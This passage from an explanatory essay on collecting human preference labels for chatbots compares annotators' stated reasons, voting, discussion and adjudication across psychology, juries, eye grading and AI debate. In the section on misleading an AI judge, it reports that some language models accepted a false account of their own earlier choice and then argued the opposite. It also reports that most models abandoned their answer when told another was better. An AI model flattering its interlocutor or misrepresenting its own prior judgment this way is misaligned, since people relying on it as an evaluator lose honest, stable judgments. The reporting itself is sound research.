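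Statistics may help a developer decide which questions have one right answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model a label as

label = true answer + difficulty of the item + annotator's tendencies + momentary noise

Researchers then compare a model that assumes one true answer per item with one that lets the true answer differ between annotators, to see which suits the task better. Adding annotators tends to cancel out individual tendencies and noise, but not an error that the item leads nearly everyone to make, such as overlooking a liver risk.

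Someone has to weigh the separate judgements against each other to arrive at one reply, as with a list of written principles. Coyne points out that a single overall score already contains a hidden weighting of this kind, and that the developer can also ask whether the weighting itself should follow the designers' wishes, evidence or a representative group. In the painkiller example, almost anyone would put safety first.

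People may also disagree about which role suits a question. Coyne accepts that who won the 2020 US election is a factual question, but he would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should answer it, because refusing to answer affects democratic legitimacy. If people think there is a fact about whether a joke demeans people, they will want to settle it by the best argument, while those who think it depends on a community's standards will want a survey. Coyne calls this a metaethical question, one about what moral judgements are, and dividing the annotation task doesn't answer it.

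## Whether annotators' stated reasons can be trusted

Coyne's specialists and the adjudicator in the notice-and-comment procedure would both rely on what annotators write. A critic can object that if people choose on impulse and make up an explanation when asked, an adjudicator would learn nothing from the explanation about what decided the vote. Psychologists have collected evidence for this view since the 1970s, and a study has now tested it directly on people comparing chatbot answers.

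### Stockings, faces and moral judgements

In a well-known experiment, passers-by judged four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when researchers asked. People talked about differences between the stockings instead. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded from this and similar evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements.

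In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people explain choices they hadn't made. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and picked the one they found more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. They pointed out the swap only 13% of the time, and otherwise seemed to accept the wrong face as their choice. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a later study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and some defended the opposite of what they had said earlier.

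The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgements come from fast, automatic reactions and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. If he is right, both sides in the dispute about the joke may be using their written reasons to defend a gut feeling.

### Swapped chatbot answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. After ten of these choices, a new page showed them one of the two answers and asked them to justify picking it. Six of these pages showed the answer they had picked, and four showed the one they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

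Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 people mentioned none of their four swaps. One of these 39 had compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chosen the one that traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky. The page then showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer himself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and cited the line about brightness.

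Wu sorted the explanations by what they described.

| What the explanation described | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the participant had chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that matched the chosen answer |
| The answer on the screen | 21% | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped answer contained |
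| Neither in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

People invented reasons much less often than the 91% figure suggests. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer. Among the 111 unnoticed swaps where the explanation was specific enough to trace, 69 (62%) still described the answer the participant had chosen. Wu attributes this to implicit memory of the choice. Some participants may also have written from memory without rereading the page. The vague explanations are a separate problem, because an adjudicator cannot use "I like it" even if it is sincere.

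The experiment had only fifty participants, and language models did most of the sorting. Professional annotation software often keeps both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many may not have had a firm preference to remember. The experiment shows that people can justify an answer they rejected. But ordinary annotation software doesn't swap answers, and the experiment can't show how often people make up reasons for answers they did choose.

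### People who notice and say nothing

Some people in these experiments saw the swap and didn't mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to pick the more beautiful of two photographs, and replaced the chosen photograph eight times. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't report, which suggests surprise. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

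In a second experiment, Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white photographs of faces, as earlier choice-blindness studies had. This time participants could identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Some people probably do fail to notice a swap, especially when the options look alike.

Nine of Wu's participants described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards but had not objected during the task. Wu argues that noticing makes no practical difference, because the developer receives the same data either way. But the remedy depends on whether the annotator noticed. A paid worker who assumes the software has made a mistake might report it if the page had a button for doing so, but the button wouldn't help someone who doesn't know what she chose.

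In some settings, people describe their own priorities very well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44. For choices between films, the average correlation was 0.57.

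Morris and colleagues tested whether participants could have worked out their priorities by looking back at their own choices. They showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to guess the weights accurately. These observers achieved correlations of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so participants apparently knew something about themselves that their choices didn't reveal.

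The task was easier to describe than most annotation tasks. The researchers listed the features in advance and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A developer could similarly help annotators by listing the criteria before they compare the answers. Wu also suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. CoVal's participants, however, rated and wrote criteria only after ranking the answers.

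### Misleading an AI judge

A developer who distrusts human explanations can't avoid the problem just by using AI judges, because they can also explain choices they didn't make. Wu had 15 language models choose between two answers and give reasons, then calmly replied as if each model had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected the false reply. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 first preferred an answer because it returned to practical steps. After the false reply, it criticised the same answer as an unnecessary tangent.

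Several models caught the mistake mainly because their own reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models state a choice without reasons, four of the 15 became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the mistake 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. Six models still caught it nearly every time.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu told the models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that took this test as Wu had designed it, the median rate of switching to the other answer was 91%. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so current rates may differ. But a developer who plans to have an AI system examine objections should check that it doesn't simply agree with whoever spoke last.

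### Votes with no opinion behind them

Unreliable explanations would favour counting votes only if votes were more reliable, and they are open to a similar doubt. Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about what the person values:

- A non-attitude is a response with no preference behind it. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting on three occasions, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.
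- A constructed preference is one that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out. An annotator rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or a careless reading. When a chatbot merely repeated the user's prompt, one person rated the reply 47 and 1.
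- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's real values or tastes, though even these can shift somewhat.

They propose four tests to tell these apart. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare a person's answers to related questions. A genuine preference should stay mostly consistent across all four.

In chatbot ratings from the PRISM survey, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they picked the cases for being inconsistent, these shares don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently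 worded version. Such extremes were unusual. When prompts differed only in wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

The filtering that reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm also used PluriHarms. That figure needs careful reading because, in simulated panels of five annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but drawing only from the less consistent half also changed it on 11. The measure of consistency is debatable too. It is based on how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, so someone who carefully separates dangerous questions about self-harm from innocent ones could look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

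Even without that result, the examples are a problem for counting votes. If nine annotators had no view and picked at random, they would split 7–2 or more unevenly about 18% of the time, and the tally would look like a real majority. Mild preferences seem especially unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had said "much better".

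A reward model's accuracy may not reveal the damage done by wrong labels. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, a small reward model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by less than one percentage point. Yet reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. For a larger model, it took about 33% to halve the gap.

Consistency tests also can't show when annotators read vague instructions differently, since an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, which is a way of collecting reasons.

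### Rereading explanations a month later

One way to test explanations is to show them to people again, including the people who wrote them. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VARIERR NLI*. Four annotators read 500 short texts, each paired with a statement, and labelled whether the text implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. They could give more than one label and wrote a sentence to explain each, producing 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They weren't told who had written which, though they might have remembered their own.

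One text says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for preprints (advertising inserts printed in advance) because marginal costs are very low. The statement is that newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation | Did its author still accept it? | How many of the other three accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | No | None |
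| Neither | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | Yes | All three |
| Neither | The text doesn't give a maximum price | Yes | All three |
| Contradicted | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | No | Two |

The original labels were two votes for "neither" and one for each alternative, and counting them doesn't show which minority label might be defensible. The explanations show that nothing in the text supports "implied", and the annotator who chose it withdrew it. "Contradicted" is harder to dismiss. It depends on reading the lowest price as the only price, and the annotator who chose it also withdrew it, perhaps after reading the explanations for "neither", but two of the other annotators still found it reasonable.

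Across the dataset, annotators stood by 89% of their own explanations, and at least two of the three other annotators accepted 83%. Agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels whose explanations had been rejected by the annotators who wrote them, and to 0.69 when they instead removed labels whose explanations the other annotators had rejected. Some of this rise comes from the method itself, because removing rejected labels tends to leave the ones people agree on. But the researchers had chosen items on which people were known to disagree, so the high approval rates are good evidence that many dissenting labels had sensible explanations.

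Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether reading explanations helps to find mistakes. They counted a label as a mistake if the annotators who gave it had rejected all their own explanations for it. They ranked the labels from most to least suspicious and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how well it put the mistakes at the top. A random ranking scored 15. Ranking labels by how many of 100 crowd workers had chosen them scored 32.5, and ranking them by the three other annotators' verdicts on the explanations scored 46.5.

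Simply counting the four trained annotators' labels scored 40.8. Most of the advantage over the crowd of 100 therefore came from having different annotators, and reading explanations added about six points.

### How much depends on the reader

Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgements in 2026 and found that whether an explanation was accepted depended far more on who judged it than on who wrote it. On their model's scale, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges and 0.13 between authors. For a typical item, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept an explanation about 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average would accept it about 97% of the time. The equivalent difference between authors would move the rate only from about 89% to 92%. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest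 that the choice of adjudicator could decide many disputes.

No annotator's explanations did much better than anyone else's, which is mildly reassuring given Sanders's worry that eloquent people win arguments. But most of the annotators were master's students in computational linguistics, who probably write more alike than the public does.

Annotators differed much more in how readily they withdrew their own labels, so the 89% approval rate may partly reflect stubbornness. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but some of that link is automatic because the researchers identified ambiguity partly from the pattern of labels. More surprisingly, annotators were less likely to reject their own explanations on those items. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement came from stable differences in how people read the texts.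 A vote would treat many of these readings as mistakes, although the annotators who gave them still thought they made sense a month later.

### What caused a choice, and whether the reason is good

None of this proves that the explanations caused the labels. An annotator could choose by instinct, invent a convincing reason and find it just as convincing a month later. For many disputes that doesn't matter, because whether a rationale gives a good reason is a separate question from whether it describes what made the annotator choose.

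*Stranger than Fiction* gives three possible explanations of the stocking experiment. Sylvia thinks the right-hand pair is the brightest and chooses it for that reason, so she describes her choice accurately but is wrong about the stockings. Roberto has no idea what influenced him and makes up the story about brightness. Swati takes the question "why?" as a request to justify her choice, so she looks for something good about the stockings and doesn't try to describe what caused her to choose them. All three might give the same answer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that people who cite the stocking case as proof that introspection is untrustworthy have misunderstood what introspection is supposed to detect.

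Suppose the annotator who preferred reply B had really chosen it because it was shorter. When asked to explain her choice, she reread both replies, noticed that A omitted the liver warning and wrote that down. Her rationale would misstate why she chose B, but the danger to the user would be the same, and an adjudicator would have to check the same facts. Similarly, the court in *Portland Cement* didn't need to know why Striker had examined the dust figures.

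An annotator can also understand exactly why she made a choice and still have a bad reason for it. She might choose A because she sincerely believes that alcohol makes the painkiller safer, which is false and dangerous. A pharmacist would catch this error, which a check of her sincerity would miss.

Choice blindness is therefore a weaker objection to adjudication than it first seems. The participant who praised the swapped answer about Lucifer had misremembered their choice, but an adjudicator could still see that the answer calls Lucifer a planet. Somebody does have to check invented reasons, and a fluent one may look worth checking. There are fewer to check if annotators can leave the box empty or write that they have no strong view.

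The cause of a choice matters more when developers train a model on explanations. If annotators prefer longer answers but write that they chose the more accurate one, a reward model could learn to cite accuracy while still rewarding length. Researchers who derive principles from explanations face the same risk. Testing the principles against people's choices, as Bell and colleagues did, offers some protection.

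It also matters when an annotator's experience is the evidence, as when someone objects to the joke and remembers taunts from her schooldays. No reference book can confirm that this is why she objected, but other members of the group could say whether people use the punchline as a taunt. If they confirm that people do, the objection no longer depends on how well she understands her own reaction.

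## Whether discussion gives better answers than voting

If the annotator who noticed the liver risk tells the other eight, she may persuade them, or they may talk her out of it. Researchers have compared discussion with voting on puzzles, estimates, medical images and political questions. Discussion does best when somebody can show the others that an answer is right.

### A puzzle that groups solve

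In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4, or just E. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

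The psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to US college students in 1998. Only 9% of the students who worked alone solved it, but 15 of 20 groups of five or six (75%) did. If five people each had a 9% chance of being right and voted, the majority would be right less than 1% of the time. Only about 40% of such groups would contain anyone able to solve the puzzle alone, so some groups must have worked it out together rather than being persuaded by a member who already had the answer. Later studies found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

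The puzzle suits discussion because anyone who hears the argument about the 7 can check it immediately. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that a member with the right answer persuades a group more easily when the others can check it. On mathematical problems, one such member is usually enough. On vocabulary and general knowledge, that member often needs a second person's support, and on matters of opinion the majority tends to win. The liver warning is closest to general knowledge, so the annotator who raises it may not convince the others unless she can show them a reference. Moshman cautions in a later chapter on group reasoning that groups can also be less rational than their members.

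### Estimates from a crowd

In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues published an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Each person estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed some of the questions and agreed on joint answers. The average of the joint answers from four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's original estimates. The experiment tested averaging rather than voting, but both rely on independent errors cancelling out.

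Seeing other people's answers doesn't always make a group more accurate. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) calls the human evidence on social influence mixed. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions five times each. Students who saw one another's estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole didn't become more accurate. One likely explanation for the different result in Buenos Aires is that the groups there could explain their estimates, while the Zurich students saw only numbers. Annotators who see only a vote count, such as 7–2, also lack the reasons behind it.

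### Annotators who argue before labelling

Several systems have crowd workers exchange arguments about labels. MicroTalk (2016) shows a worker a counterargument from someone who chose the other label and prompts her to reconsider. Cicero (2019) puts workers who disagree into a live text discussion. The Cicero paper tested both approaches on a task in which workers judged whether a sentence stated that a person lived or died in a place. Live discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a single exchange of arguments.

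Live discussion is slow and expensive. In a 2018 experiment by Mike Schaekermann and colleagues, some people took up to four hours to label and discuss ten items. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) tried replacing the human opponent with a chatbot built on Claude 3 Haiku. Each of 133 people labelled one sentence about where somebody lived or died, and one Amazon review that might be sarcastic. The chatbot then asked them Socratic questions about what their evidence was, whether anything pointed the other way and what would change their minds. It had instructions not to use outside knowledge. People could then change their labels.

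On the 71 sentence labels with a known right answer, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, a net gain of eight labels. In the 2018 experiment, which used the same sentences, it had risen only from 47.2% to 48.9%. On sarcasm, which often has no definite answer, people changed 6% of their labels after talking to the chatbot, not significantly different from the 11% in 2018.

The comparison is weak because Khadar and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to a chatbot or a human discussion, and the 2018 figures include items that needed no discussion because people mostly agreed. There was also no group that reviewed its labels without discussing them.

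The accuracy gain itself is open to doubt. The right answer was "not expressed" for 63% of the 71 labels, so a person who always gave that answer would have done almost as well as participants did after the chat. The whole improvement came from people switching to "not expressed", and the number of correct "expressed" labels fell slightly. The chatbot sometimes wrongly told people that a sentence had to state the relationship outright, which may have pushed some of them towards the more common answer without improving their reasoning. Participants also became more confident than their accuracy justified. The share of labels they were "very sure" about rose from 58% to 85% across both tasks, but more than a third of the checkable sentence labels were still wrong.

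### Doctors grading photographs of the eye

The closest match to adjudicating a disputed label comes from medicine. Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-step scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs. They then discussed each image they disagreed on until all three accepted one grade.

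Each specialist alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that these final grades rated moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three would have caught 88.1%. The remaining 11.9%, or 25 of 210 images, were identified only through discussion. Because the panel discussed only disputed images, at least one specialist must have dissented on each of the 25, and a majority label would have discarded that dissent.

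However, the panel's final grade is also the standard for accuracy, so adjudication scores 100% by definition. Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 images, and 97 of those changes were towards more severe disease. If discussion made the specialists overcautious, this standard would count some of the majority's correct grades as missed disease.

Two findings suggest that most of the changes were corrections. First, many of the errors had identifiable causes. When three other eye doctors graded the same photographs, their majority grade differed from the panel's on 193 images. A specialist who reviewed these differences attributed 69 to missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and 39 to confusion between real damage and artefacts such as dust on the lens. Second, adjudicated grades are repeatable. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*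 reports that four panels working remotely agreed closely with the standard procedure, scoring 0.92 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Panels could still share a mistake, but chance or one forceful specialist is unlikely to explain the results.

Some of the disputes came from the grading scale. Many disagreements disappeared once the specialists agreed on more exact boundaries between the grades. A developer could likewise reduce disagreement among annotators by using a few disputed labels to clarify a guideline.

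A developer also doesn't need to adjudicate every example. Krause and colleagues trained a grading algorithm on about 1.7 million photographs and used only 3,737 adjudicated ones to tune it. The algorithm performed about as well as individual specialists, though larger images and more training data also contributed. Medicine has no settled practice for resolving disagreements between graders. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers 167 sets of eye images, found that researchers variously used discussion, majority vote or a senior doctor's decision.

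### The Habermas Machine's experiments

Political questions, such as whether the voting age should be 16, have no answer key, so experiments on them mostly measure what participants think of the result. The best-known experiments used the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for drafting group statements. More than 5,700 people took part, according to Zaghouani. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterward.

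*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reviews how much influence minorities had on statements that a system revised after participants criticised them. In the first statements, a minority's influence roughly matched its size, so a lone dissenter in a group of five would have had about a fifth of the influence. After the revision, minorities had more influence than their share of the group.

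Supporters of deliberation can see this as a merit. People who like a draft have little to add, so most criticism comes from those it fails to represent, and a procedure that responds to criticism will move towards their views. The majority had already shaped the first draft. Participants also approved of the revised statements more than the originals, even after the researchers controlled for the extra time and effort, which suggests that the majority didn't lose much.

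Defenders of counting can fault the same result, because minorities gained influence by objecting and the system doesn't check whether an objection is sound. A participant who understood this could exaggerate her complaints to move the statement toward her view.

Which reading is better depends on how much the majority gives up in the revision. It gives up almost nothing when a liver warning is added to a friendly reply. A dispute over a label has less room for compromise. All nine annotators might agree that jokes about religion are sometimes acceptable, but the developer still wouldn't know what to do with this joke.

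The experiments are also partly evidence for voting. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election among drafts contributed most to the statements' popularity. The system can generate 32 drafts and predict how everyone would rank them, which gives a group far more options than it could write itself. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) adds that high rankings don't show that deliberation succeeded, because success depends on how deliberation affects what people know and understand.

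### Conformity and polarisation

People sometimes give up a correct answer just because others disagree. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. People almost never made mistakes on their own, but they followed the actors about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, people conformed roughly a quarter as often. They also conformed less when they could write their answers privately. An annotator who is outvoted 8–1 is therefore under much more pressure than one with an ally.

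Discussion can also make a group more extreme, an effect called group polarisation. In 2000 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman reported on about 500 mock juries of six, which decided how severely to punish companies that had harmed people. When members favoured severe punishment, the jury usually ended up more severe than its typical member had been, and when they favoured leniency, it usually ended up more lenient. Awards of money mostly rose, and in 27% of the juries the final award was at least as high as the highest any member had wanted beforehand. By the same process, seven annotators who think the joke is harmless might talk one another into approving much worse ones.

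Discussion doesn't always polarise people. Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 Deliberative Polls, in which moderators lead small groups through balanced briefing material, and found no general tendency for groups to become more extreme. *Beyond argumentation* describes experiments with 5,000 participants, in which an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their positions. Compared with reflective writing, this moderated extreme views on a gun-regulation question. These studies don't show that discussion improves judgement, though, because a moderate view isn't necessarily more accurate.

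Collecting everyone's first judgement independently would relieve some of the pressure, as would hiding names and vote counts. Annotators can also assess reasons without discussing them, as they did in the VariErr study.

### How often a jury's first majority wins

Trial juries must discuss a case before they decide it, and in most criminal trials in the United States they must be unanimous. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries from interviews with jurors. The table leaves out the 69 juries that were unanimous from the start.

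| First ballot | Juries | Acquitted | No verdict | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority for acquittal | 41 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Split 6–6 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Majority for conviction | 105 | 5% | 9% | 86% |

When there was a majority at the start, it won about 87% of the time. The minority persuaded the majority in only about six of 146 cases (4%) and prevented a verdict in another 8%.

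This is decent evidence that discussion seldom reverses a vote, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts were right. The first majority may usually have had the better case, as the jury theorem would predict, or the minority may have given in to pressure. Jurors could also have talked before the first ballot, so the table may miss some persuasion. If 4% of annotation disputes ended in a reversal, discussion would change about 1,000 to 1,600 labels per 100,000 comparisons, at the rates of disagreement reported earlier. That would be worth the effort if the reversals corrected dangerous mistakes, but not if most disputes were about tone.

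Requiring unanimity changes how a group talks. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed 69 mock juries of twelve a film of the same murder trial. Some juries needed all twelve votes for a verdict, some ten and some eight. The unanimous juries deliberated for 138 minutes on average, compared with 75 for those that needed eight votes. They discussed the evidence more thoroughly, and people in small minorities spoke more. Juries that could decide by majority tended to vote early and stop once they had enough votes.

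The eye specialists also had to reach full agreement, which may be why dissenters on that panel had so much effect. Under the same rule, the annotators who preferred reply A would have to deal with the liver warning before they could settle on a label. But the person who disliked A's tone, or someone with a false belief about the drug, could hold out just as long. Requiring unanimity ensures that the group hears an objection, but it also gives the most stubborn person as much power as the best informed. If the annotators can't agree, a developer can at least leave the item out of the training data, which is much easier than retrying a defendant.

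### AI models that vote, debate or read

Experiments with AI models can compare discussion and voting thousands of times on the same questions. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small language model answer questions from seven tests. The copies either voted straight away or first read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds.

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Llama3.1-8B |
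|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting therefore accounted for most of the benefit of having several copies, and debate often lost some of it. Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a copy's belief in the right answer is a/n, where n is the total weight of its beliefs and a is the weight on that answer. It then sees m answers, of which c are right, and counts each as one more unit of evidence:

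new belief = (a + c) / (n + m)

If every copy has the same chance p of answering correctly, then a = pn and c is on average pm. The expected new belief is (pn + pm) / (n + m), which is p again. A single debate may move the copies towards the correct answer or away from it, but on average debate doesn't change their chance of answering correctly. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The proof assumes that each copy only counts the others' answers, so it shows that debate is useless when debaters treat one another as voters. A supporter of deliberation would agree. In the experiments, small language models behaved much as the formula predicts. In another test, the researchers froze a copy's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, the Qwen model's average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% in ordinary debate. No developer could do this without already knowing the answers,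 but the result shows that copies often reached right answers during debate and then abandoned them.

A model can learn to recognise a right answer that only a minority of attempts reached. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model to read eight attempts at a mathematics problem and write a final solution. Its training included many problems on which the most common answer was wrong. On AIME25, a contest for strong high-school students, a single attempt was right 35.7% of the time, a majority vote of eight attempts 45.9%, and the trained model 50.0%. The model's advantage over voting was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and they did about equally well when the majority was large.

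The same model without the extra training scored 44.9%, slightly worse than voting. Using a reward model to pick the best of the eight attempts did even worse, at about 40%. Reading arguments therefore helps only if the reader is good at it. Zhao and colleagues could train their model to do this because every problem had a checkable answer.

### Finding a fault and counting who found it

Voting does much worse when the task is to notice mistakes. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked panels of AI models to find the faulty steps in 200 long solutions to hard mathematics problems. When a step counted as faulty only if most of the panel flagged it, the panels found 38% to 63% of the errors. They raised few false alarms. But different models spotted different errors, and the vote discarded most of the errors that only one model had found.

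Suppose each of nine annotators independently has a 20% chance of noticing that a reply omits a serious risk. At least one will notice about 87% of the time, but a majority will notice only about 2% of the time. In a vote, annotators who missed the problem are counted as having judged that there isn't one.

Pooling everyone's findings also adds false alarms. If each of the nine has a 5% chance of objecting to a faultless reply, 37% of faultless replies will draw at least one objection, so someone has to check the objections. In *Reasoning Jury*, the panels checked them by debating under a moderator, itself a language model. The moderator accepted a fault if most of the panel endorsed it, or if one member raised it and nobody contested it. The second condition closely resembles the internet engineers' rough consensus.

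In one panel of five models, the best member scored 65.4 out of 100 on a measure that balances finding errors against raising false alarms, and the panel scored 80.8 after debate. Pooling everything that any member had flagged into one list produced most of this gain, and debate beat that list in only four of six panels. Wang and colleagues scored only whether the panels had located the faulty steps, so debate may also have produced better explanations that the test didn't measure.

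### From AI models to people

The case for pooling applies fairly well to people, because it depends only on different people noticing different things. Among the specialists who graded eye photographs, a dissenter had often seen something that the other two missed. People may benefit even more than copies of one model, since a pharmacist and a teacher know different things. AI-written opinions can be very alike. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) let AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic.

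The finding that debate adds little to a vote carries over less well to people. Groups of students solved the Wason task far more often than any vote of individuals could have, so people can judge an argument by more than its number of supporters. However, a language model doesn't risk its job or its colleagues' goodwill by dissenting, so experiments with models leave out some of the pressures that Asch and the jury researchers studied.

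Almost all the AI results also come from questions with a right answer. *Debate or Vote* did include one test in which the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Every method scored between 44% and 54%, where guessing would give 50%, so the test can't show whether debate or voting is better at judging a friendly tone or a joke about religion.

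## Who judges the objections and how the process can be abused

Anyone can check a 7–2 vote by recounting it, but someone has to judge whether an objection is sound, and that person may be ignorant, biased or in a hurry. How much that matters depends on who the judge is and who can check their work.

### Five possible judges

| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Good on the guidelines, patchy on medicine or religion | Low | Moderate |
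| Fellow annotators | About the same as the objector's | Moderate, if they judge anonymously | Moderate, since it takes several |
| Experts | High, but only in their own field | Fairly high | High |
| Outside reviewer | Varies | High, if the developer can't dismiss her | High |
| AI model | Broad but uneven | Depends on who trains and instructs it | Very low |

Fellow annotators judge objections better than one might expect. In the VariErr study, annotators admitted to a mistaken label on 188 of the 500 items, while their peers rejected a label on 258. But peers often share blind spots. The eight annotators, for example, didn't know about the liver risk.

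Coyne's division of the task would work for objections too, with a pharmacist ruling on the liver risk and the developer's staff on tone. But the staff are badly placed to judge a complaint that their own guideline is harmful. The developer would still choose who judges each objection, which gives it considerable influence over the result.

### How much room a judge has

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, borrow the legal idea of discretion. They use it for the latitude annotators have in deciding which answer is better under a set of principles. They sort pairs of answers into three cases:

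- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, so the principles settle the matter.
- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some the other, so the annotator must decide which matter more.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer, so the annotator can choose freely and no principle explains the choice.

The painkiller replies are a case of conflict if the list includes both friendliness and warning about health risks, but a case of consensus in favour of A if it includes only friendliness.

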